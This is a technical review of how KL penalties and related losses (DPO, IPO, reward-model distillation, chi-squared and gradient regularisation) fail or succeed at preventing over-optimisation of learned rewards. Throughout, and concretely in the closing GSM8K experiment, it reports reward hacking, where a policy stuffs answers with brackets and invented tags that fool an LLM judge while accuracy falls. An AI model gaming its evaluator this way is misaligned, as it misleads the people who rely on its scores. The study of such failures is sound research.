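Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the optimal margin is infinite for every value of $\beta$, even though the DPO loss is derived from the KL-penalised objective and still contains $\beta$. Some related losses have a finite optimum, but that doesn't prevent a policy from moving probability to text that no annotator has judged.

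### From the best policy back to the reward

Under KL control, the best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

$Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin. With $w$ for the preferred response and $l$ for the rejected one,

$$m = \beta G, \qquad G = \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}.$$

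DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss and minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta G)$ by changing the policy. The term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, and the trained policy gives A nine times as often as B. Then $G$ is 2.20. At $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.22 and the loss is 0.589. To reach a margin of 2.40, the policy would have to make A about 26 billion times as likely as B.

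No KL divergence appears in this loss, and $\beta$ only rescales $G$. The loss's slope with respect to $G$ is $-\beta(1-\sigma(\beta G))$, which is negative at every finite $G$. However, $\beta$ does affect how fast $G$ grows. If $G$ starts at zero and follows the slope for a training time $t$, then $\beta G + e^{\beta G} = \beta^2 t + 1$. The table shows the result at $t=1{,}000$ for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

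| $\beta$ | Margin $\beta G$ | $G$ | Probability of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 21.8 | About 1 in 3 billion |
| 1 | 6.90 | 6.90 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.15 | 24% |

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference for a long time, but only because training is unfinished. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but can't change where training ends up.

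### The argument from deterministic preferences

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the infinite margin that the Bradley-Terry model requires for a unanimous pair. Dividing that margin by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the best policy never produces the rejected response. The KL penalty therefore weakens as preferences become more deterministic, and a pair with only one label always looks fully deterministic.

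The Bradley-Terry model measures preference in log odds, so raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about one unit of reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

Wills and colleagues' 2026 analysis of DPO doesn't change this conclusion. Under their formula, contested pairs have a finite optimum. For a 70–30 split, the optimal $G$ is 8.5 at $\beta=0.1$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum, DPO has the same optimal policy as two-stage training, which fits that reward model and then optimises a policy against it with a KL penalty. They suggest that two-stage training suffers less in practice because developers underfit the reward model, so its margins stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect.

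They don't test this explanation, and it is incomplete. Developers can stop DPO early too, and a margin of 2.18 at $\beta=0.1$ implies the same $G$ of 21.8 in either method. Two-stage training still offers more control, because a developer can regularise the reward model and rescale its scores before choosing $\beta$. In DPO, any update that increases the margin also moves the policy.

### A squared loss with a fixed target

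As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which rewards a response for its average probability of winning instead of the log odds. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty remains effective even when annotators are unanimous. With two options, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, the best policy chooses the winner with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. That probability is 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 51% at $\beta=10$.

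For a dataset of comparisons, the loss becomes

$$\Big(G - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The factor of one half comes from including each comparison in the loss in both orders. The target for $G$ is $1/\beta$ in the annotator's order and 0 in the reverse order, so the loss is smallest at the midpoint, $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ this overall target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e^5$, or about 148. Some papers set the overall target at $1/\beta$ instead, which would be 10 here, so the same $\beta$ can set different targets in different experiments.

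The Beta prior sets a constant margin for a reward model, and KL control then divides that margin by $\beta$. IPO's target is similar, with an implicit margin $\beta G$ of 0.5 for every $\beta$. A uniform Beta prior would give the same margin at $\lambda(N)\approx1.54$, so IPO is much more conservative than a Beta prior with $\lambda(N)=0.1$. The next table gives the best $G$ at $\beta=0.1$ for a given share of annotators who prefer A.

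| Share preferring A | DPO | Beta prior with $\lambda(N)=0.1$, then KL control | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 22.9 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 24.0 | 5.0 |

The optimal $G$ under IPO is proportional to the majority's lead in votes. But if the network memorises single labels, the last row applies to every pair, as with the Beta prior.

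Fixed targets can also conflict. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO gives each of these pairs a $G$ of 5, which puts a and c 10 apart. If annotators also prefer a to c, that pair gets its own target of 5, and the best fit to all three targets puts a and c about 6.7 apart. Fisch and colleagues object that more evidence for a over c should not bring them closer together. The Beta prior's fixed margin has the same effect when one model scores all three responses.

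### Bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on bandit problems, where a policy chooses among a few options without a prompt. One dataset contained the three comparisons just described. They gave each policy one adjustable logit per option, trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing a, whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when $\beta$ was large. At $\beta=1$, the exact IPO optimum chooses a 45% of the time, b 32% and c 23%.

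In another experiment, the paper reports that DPO reduces the probability of c, an option that never wins, to zero for every $\beta$. The printed dataset can't produce this result, because it contains only a beating b and b beating a, so the loss doesn't depend on c. The claim is still correct for an option that loses every comparison it appears in.

The last example has four options with known preference probabilities. Option 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time, while option 1 beats option 2 99% of the time but usually loses to options 3 and 4. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO chose option 4 and DPO chose option 1, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. That explanation is doubtful because, if all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their total probability of winning, so DPO's exact optimum should also favour option 4. The difference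 may have come from the sampling or the training.

### Where the probability goes

A finite $G$ doesn't guarantee a sensible policy, because $G$ measures only the relative probability of two responses. Fisch and colleagues study DPO on pairs that share no responses, with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that a policy reaches the lowest possible loss if the rejected responses approach zero probability and the preferred ones stay above zero. Such a policy can still make the preferred responses extremely unlikely and put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset.

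Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that gives the preferred response 90% of the time and the rejected one 10% has a DPO loss of 0.589. A policy that gives the preferred response a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the rejected one $10^{-60}$ has a loss of 0.000004, even though it almost always writes something else.

Fisch and colleagues also show how training can lead to such a policy, using a bag-of-words model that draws each word independently. Suppose the vocabulary has five equally likely words, the preferred response is "air scatters blue light" and the rejected one is "sea scatters blue light". The three shared words cancel from $G$, so training only raises the score of "air" and lowers that of "sea". When $G$ reaches 5, the probability of the preferred sentence has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.0002, and that of "air air air air" has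 risen to 0.41. IPO's target at $\beta=0.1$ is exactly 5, so a finite optimum does not prevent this.

Real language models take word order into account, so they needn't fail this badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a falling probability for preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. Developers usually train the reference policy on those responses first. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on them is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which has to become negative as the policy moves away from the reference. In the paper's experiments, quality improved at first as this average fell, and declined only when it fell further.

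Rafailov and colleagues give a simple example in which the data don't determine a unique optimal policy. If one annotator prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the DPO loss is lowest when a and b are equally likely. A policy that splits evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that almost always chooses an unseen option c and gives a and b equal probability. For IPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce, and they show that many optima exist when one response is missing. Preference datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible text.

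### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\beta G)$. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

All three methods showed over-optimisation. As the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew, its win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with separate reward models. With a small $\beta$, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch, so limiting training to one epoch did not prevent over-optimisation.

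IPO did better than DPO and SLiC. It generally ended at a lower KL for a given $\beta$, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, although its loss stops falling at a margin of 1. This is probably because the hinge loss is flat beyond that margin, so updates from other pairs can push $G$ higher without increasing the loss, while IPO's squared loss pulls it back. But IPO's advantage was smaller in the smaller models, so the shape of the loss isn't the only factor.

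The decline barely showed in the training measurements. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences barely correlated with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its preference accuracy could easily miss the best policy.

To see where the probability went, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree of choices. With all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison. This supports the view that limited data coverage contributes to the decline alongside large margins.

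### Distilling an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues return to an explicit reward model $r$ but keep DPO's simple training. They fit the policy's implicit margin to the reward model's margin with a squared loss:

$$\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \beta G(y_1,y_2)\big)^2.$$

This method is called reward-model distillation. The best $G$ is the reward margin divided by $\beta$, so it is finite whenever the reward scores are finite. If the data cover every pair of possible responses, the policy that minimises this loss is also the best policy under KL control. The pairs don't need human labels, so a developer can add as many as the computing budget allows.

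Distillation only transfers the reward model's margins to the policy, so inflated margins still produce an extreme policy unless a KL term or another regulariser limits them before distillation.

Fisch and colleagues also propose adding a KL penalty, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, to the loss. They call DPO with this penalty pessimistic DPO. The penalty reverses the direction used in KL control, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response that the reference policy produces approaches zero. In a simplified calculation for one pair, with the KL measured only on the responses in the data, the optimal margin is $\log(\beta/\gamma - 1)$ when $\gamma$ is small enough. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$ this is 2.20, so an explicit KL term creates a finite optimum, which DPO's $\beta$ doesn't do.

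They tested these methods on the same summarisation task. They relabelled the comparisons with an "oracle" reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, and built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won no more than half the time, every method that used distillation scored significantly higher with the oracle than DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO brought no benefit over the distillation methods. The gain therefore seems to come from the explicit reward model, since a finite optimum alone wasn't enough.

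The best results on these sets came from distilling five reward models at once, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. This method requires the developer to know which bias to vary. On a dataset of requests for help with no added bias, the five-model policy won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

### A divergence that penalises rare responses more

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty for moving towards responses that the data barely cover. Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), adds the chi-squared divergence

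$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\Big)^2.$$

If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 6.9 but the chi-squared divergence is about 500. The larger number reflects how little one can learn about that response from the reference policy's samples. Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most a constant times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times its error on the reference policy's responses.

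$\chi$PO keeps a KL term as well, because the derivation only works if the best policy gives every response nonzero probability. Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The extra $z$ matters most for responses whose probability has increased a lot. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy produces it 69% of the time under the KL penalty alone and 0.09% of the time under both penalties.

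In one example from the $\chi$PO paper, a safe option has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare options have rewards of 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The data may contain neither rare option, in which case the reward model can easily confuse them. If it does, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, DPO's policy chooses the worthless option 96% of the time. $\chi$PO's policy chooses it 0.5% of the time and almost always takes the safe option.

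In their main theorem, Huang and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ is well chosen, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward relative to any other policy $\pi'$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C = 1 + 2\chi^2(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how poorly the data cover $\pi'$. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO require them to cover every policy that training might select. Huang and colleagues also show that the penalty in pessimistic DPO doesn't give this guarantee for realistic classes of language model.

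The theorem assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and that the policy class includes the best policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and a known limit $R$, and that implicit reward margins are bounded. The bound on the shortfall contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when $R=5$. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

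The stronger divergence doesn't keep margins finite by itself. On a unanimous pair, $\log z$ still goes to minus infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, so the loss would keep falling for any $\beta$. $\chi$PO prevents this by clipping the margin at $2R$. With $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the loss stops falling once the rejected response's probability reaches about one in 66 million. Beyond that point the loss is flat, like a hinge loss, so it doesn't lower the margin again if other updates push it higher.

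## When does a KL penalty on the policy fail to prevent over-optimisation?

A KL penalty puts a price on moving away from the reference policy. It fails when the reward model overrates a response by more than that price. If the reference policy produces a response with probability $p$, a policy that always gives it has a KL of $\log(1/p)$ and pays

$$\beta\log\frac1p.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a particular response with probability one in a million. With $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty for always giving that response is $0.05 \times \ln(10^6) \approx 0.69$. If the reward model mistakenly scores the response more than 0.69 above all others, a policy that always gives it achieves a higher KL-regularised objective than the reference policy.

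The best policy changes abruptly around this threshold. It produces the overrated response 2% of the time with an error of 0.5, 90% with an error of 0.8, and 99.8% with an error of 1.0. These errors are small, since under the Bradley-Terry model a lead of 0.69 means only that people prefer a response two times in three. The same threshold applies to a family of overrated responses with a combined probability of $p$.

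Even when the margins are limited, reward-model errors can be large enough to offset the KL penalty. A Beta prior with $\lambda(N)=0.1$ gives a best margin of 2.40, and at $\beta=0.05$ an error of that size offsets the penalty on a KL of 48. Over 100 tokens, a policy can reach that KL by making each token it chooses about 1.6 times as likely as the reference policy does.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

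Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Their gold model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The KL of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

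With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$, and the gain falls to zero at four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b\,d^*$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

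Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score still depended only on the KL the policy reached. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, as if training had stopped sooner. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably raise the gold score. A well-chosen $\beta$ could therefore stop the policy near the highest gold score in this experiment, but couldn't increase that score.

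They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The algorithm they used, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. This indirect restraint seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

According to Gao and colleagues' formula, fresh comparisons should raise the peak gold score. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on the current policy's responses in each round, the predicted gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. Four rounds would make the gain at $d^*$ about 2.4 times as large as with one round. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

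The reinforcement-learning curve also fits the win rates, judged by GPT-4, that Rafailov and colleagues measured for policies trained directly on preferences. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

### How much movement the data can support

More preference data should allow a policy to move further before it over-optimises, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $f$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

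$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2fM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which also follows from the closed form for the best policy. The limit from $M$ depends on how many relevant responses the comparisons cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and if a fraction $f$ are relevant, that leaves about $2fM$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ is at most about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Once the KL exceeds roughly $\log(fM)$, increasing it further brings no extra true reward. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

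The experiments on the dependence on $M$ used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better when the labels were noise-free.

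Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training policies. Their theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Their proof assumes that the proxy equals the expected true reward given the data. Under that assumption, optimising the proxy harder can never reduce the expected true reward, though the excess KL brings no benefit. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong.

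### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues point out that the true reward then always rises with the score on average, at a rate equal to its share of the total variance. If the true reward and the error have equal variance, half of any increase in score is expected to be an increase in true reward. Optimising the score under a KL penalty doesn't reduce the expected true reward either. The optimal policy's weight $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the policy favours good responses exactly as much as it would without the error. Favouring responses with high error adds to the KL divergence but doesn't lower their expected quality.

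*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation depends on how common extreme errors in the learned reward are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. The paper proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an average learned reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes.

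A policy can over-optimise despite a KL penalty by making a rare, extremely high-scoring response more likely but still rare. Suppose the reference policy produces a worthless response with score $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and a new policy produces it with probability $10/t$. The average score rises by about 10 for any large $t$. The KL is 0.15 when $t$ is 1,000 and 0.0003 when $t$ is a million, so at $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is less than 0.01 in both cases. The new policy behaves like the reference at least 99% of the time, and its answers are no better on average. If the response's probability under the reference policy were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase in score would need a KL of about 10 in both cases.

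Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions a weaker penalty is better, but Gao and colleagues observed the opposite beyond the peak.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of text from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but the best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the language model and scored only 1.9 above average. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by about 0.02. No search can cover all possible text,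 but they found no evidence of the catastrophic case in these models.

If reward models are usually light-tailed, something else must explain the decline in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model's errors have a variance of 4 on mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on better or worse ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet a response scoring above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error as an excellent one. As the score rises, average quality approaches 0 according to the paper, but direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. In either case, selecting harder never finds the excellent responses.

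Gao and colleagues also attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors outside its training data, such as a learned tendency to score longer answers higher that persists after extra length stops improving them.

### Would bounded margins help?

A limit on every score would rule out the heavy-tailed case. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range $R$, a policy with a given KL can raise the average score by at most

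$$R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},$$

which follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how much two distributions can differ at a given KL. With $R=5$ and a KL of 0.01, the most it can gain is 0.35.

The KL term in reward-model training applies only to training pairs, so it doesn't limit the reward model's error elsewhere. A reward model could satisfy the theorem on Beta priors and still have heavy-tailed errors outside those pairs. Clipping each score, or passing it through a bounded function, limits the error everywhere.

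Bounding the average reward doesn't prevent over-optimisation when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the policy's average reward and then subtracts the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can come close to the maximum of that function with almost no KL divergence, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the reference in true quality. They also warn that clipping rewards can introduce its own error when the true reward has rare, extreme values. For example, clipping a trading system's profits would give a ruinous loss the same reward as a moderate one.

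Bounded scores don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation either. In the penalty calculation, an error of only 0.69 is enough, and the errors in the example with mediocre responses cause over-optimisation without heavy tails.

### The reference policy's own bias

KL control can also distort preferences when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reward model has learned the correct margin of 0.85. The optimal policy's share of A depends on both $\beta$ and the reference policy:

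| Reference policy gives A | Best policy at $\beta=1$ | Best policy at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 32% |

The policy matches people's preferences only in the top left cell. With a small $\beta$, the policy almost always gives the answer that a moderate majority prefers, unless the reference policy strongly favours the other answer. With $\beta=1$, the policy inherits the reference's bias and may mostly give the less popular answer. No single $\beta$ fixes this for every prompt. Producing a 70–30 split requires a $\beta$ of about 0.28 if the reference gives A 10% of the time, but a $\beta$ of 1 if the reference is unbiased.

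Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case of this bias, where the policy practically ignores the minority's preference. They argue that stopping training early can't fully remove the bias, because the optimum itself is biased, and that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove it either.

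Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for each response. On average this is the policy's entropy, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + H(\pi).$$

The optimum is $\pi(y)\propto e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives A 70% of the time regardless of the reference policy. It is also the optimum of KL control with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference. A uniform distribution over all possible text would be almost entirely gibberish, so Xiao and colleagues apply the method only to responses that resemble natural language.

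The mismatch was measured as the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. The method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which are reported as improvements of 29% and 41%. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, and a lower divergence doesn't show that people preferred the answers.

Matching also relies heavily on the reward model's margins, so an inflated margin makes the policy overconfident, as it does with KL control at $\beta=1$. Matching isn't always desirable, either. It suits questions of taste, but if 30% of annotators prefer a false answer to a factual question, few users would want the policy to give that answer 30% of the time.

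### Changing the reward signal

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept that staying close to a reference policy is a useful safeguard, but object that it also suppresses valuable improvements and leaves open what the policy should optimise. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, formalise the same concern. A given policy's KL penalty is the same whether the objective uses the learned reward or the true one, so it cancels when one objective is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is the reward model's error on that policy's responses, which grows when the training data cover those responses poorly.

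Wang and colleagues change the reward signal instead. They assume that the true scores for a prompt may differ from the learned ones by a total of up to $\delta$. For each possible set of true scores, regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for those scores. Training minimises the largest possible regret.

With two responses and a learned margin $m$ smaller than $\delta$, the solution gives the better-scoring one with probability

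$$\frac12\Big(1+\frac m\delta\Big).$$

For $m=1$ and $\delta=2$, the policy gives the better-scoring response 75% of the time. If $m$ is at least $\delta$, no allowed error can reverse the order, and the policy always gives that response. A more traditional method maximises the lowest possible reward instead of minimising regret. In the same example, it would give each response half the time, regardless of which one the reward model scores higher.

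In experiments, the regret method reached a peak gold score of 1.43 on held-out prompts, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the method based on the lowest reward. It had no explicit KL penalty and used the KL only to measure drift when setting $\delta$. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score, so this result is some evidence that correcting the reward signal can help more than restricting how far the policy moves. But the method depends on $\delta$, because if reward-model training inflates a wrong margin beyond $\delta$, the method treats that margin as fully reliable.

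### Moving the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

Developers can also keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study these reference resets. If each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the policy's probabilities by another $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $k$ rounds the result is

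$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the best policy for a single round with weight $\beta/k$, so in theory a weaker penalty could achieve anything that resets do. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better in practice. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, once with $\beta=0.3$ and resets every 200 steps, and once with $\beta=0.06$ and no resets. The formula gives both runs the same effective weight after five rounds. Their learned rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed $\beta$ matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that lowered $\beta$ in step with them.

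Resets raised this model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. They raised the rate by 7.9 and 16.1 points for two other models, while the fourth model's rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%. The gold score at a given KL can therefore depend on the route that training takes, although Gao and colleagues' runs with different penalties might suggest that it is fixed.

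Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in its score. If similar responses deserve similar scores, a reward model with many such jumps must score some responses wrongly. In a run with resets, the policy's gradient norm and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell together late in each round.

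Gradient regularisation pursues flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient length from the objective, with no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge:

| Method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
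| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every model size, even though all the methods used early stopping, so its benefit didn't come only from stopping training sooner. Gradient regularisation did best in the table, but when Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with a more accurate reward model, resets had the higher win rate, 42.4% to 40.2%. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the results, so the win rates don't test for errors in its judgement.

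The theory assumes that responses are continuous and have a meaningful distance between them, which isn't obviously true of text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward model can be wrong over a wide, flat region, where their method might even encourage exploitation. A steady preference for longer answers could be such an error, since it involves no sudden jumps in reward.

### Rewards that a program can check

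Ackermann and colleagues report that, among developers who train on automatically checked answers, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. The argument for dropping it is that a checker leaves the policy much less error to exploit. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem gets no credit for correctness, however persuasive the surrounding text, so a policy that moves far from its reference to earn this reward has usually learned to solve the problem.

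The KL penalty is the same for a rare correct solution as for an equally rare exploit. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At $\beta=0.2$, the penalty for always solving it is 1.38, which is more than the reward, and the optimal policy solves it only 13% of the time.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two sources of reward: a rule-based checker and a language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

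| Method | 0.5B, checker | 1.5B, checker | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by almost eight points and made little difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy without regularisation, and the KL penalty prevented this. When the smaller model trained with the judge and without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell, and the model filled its answers with brackets and invented tags that misled the judge.

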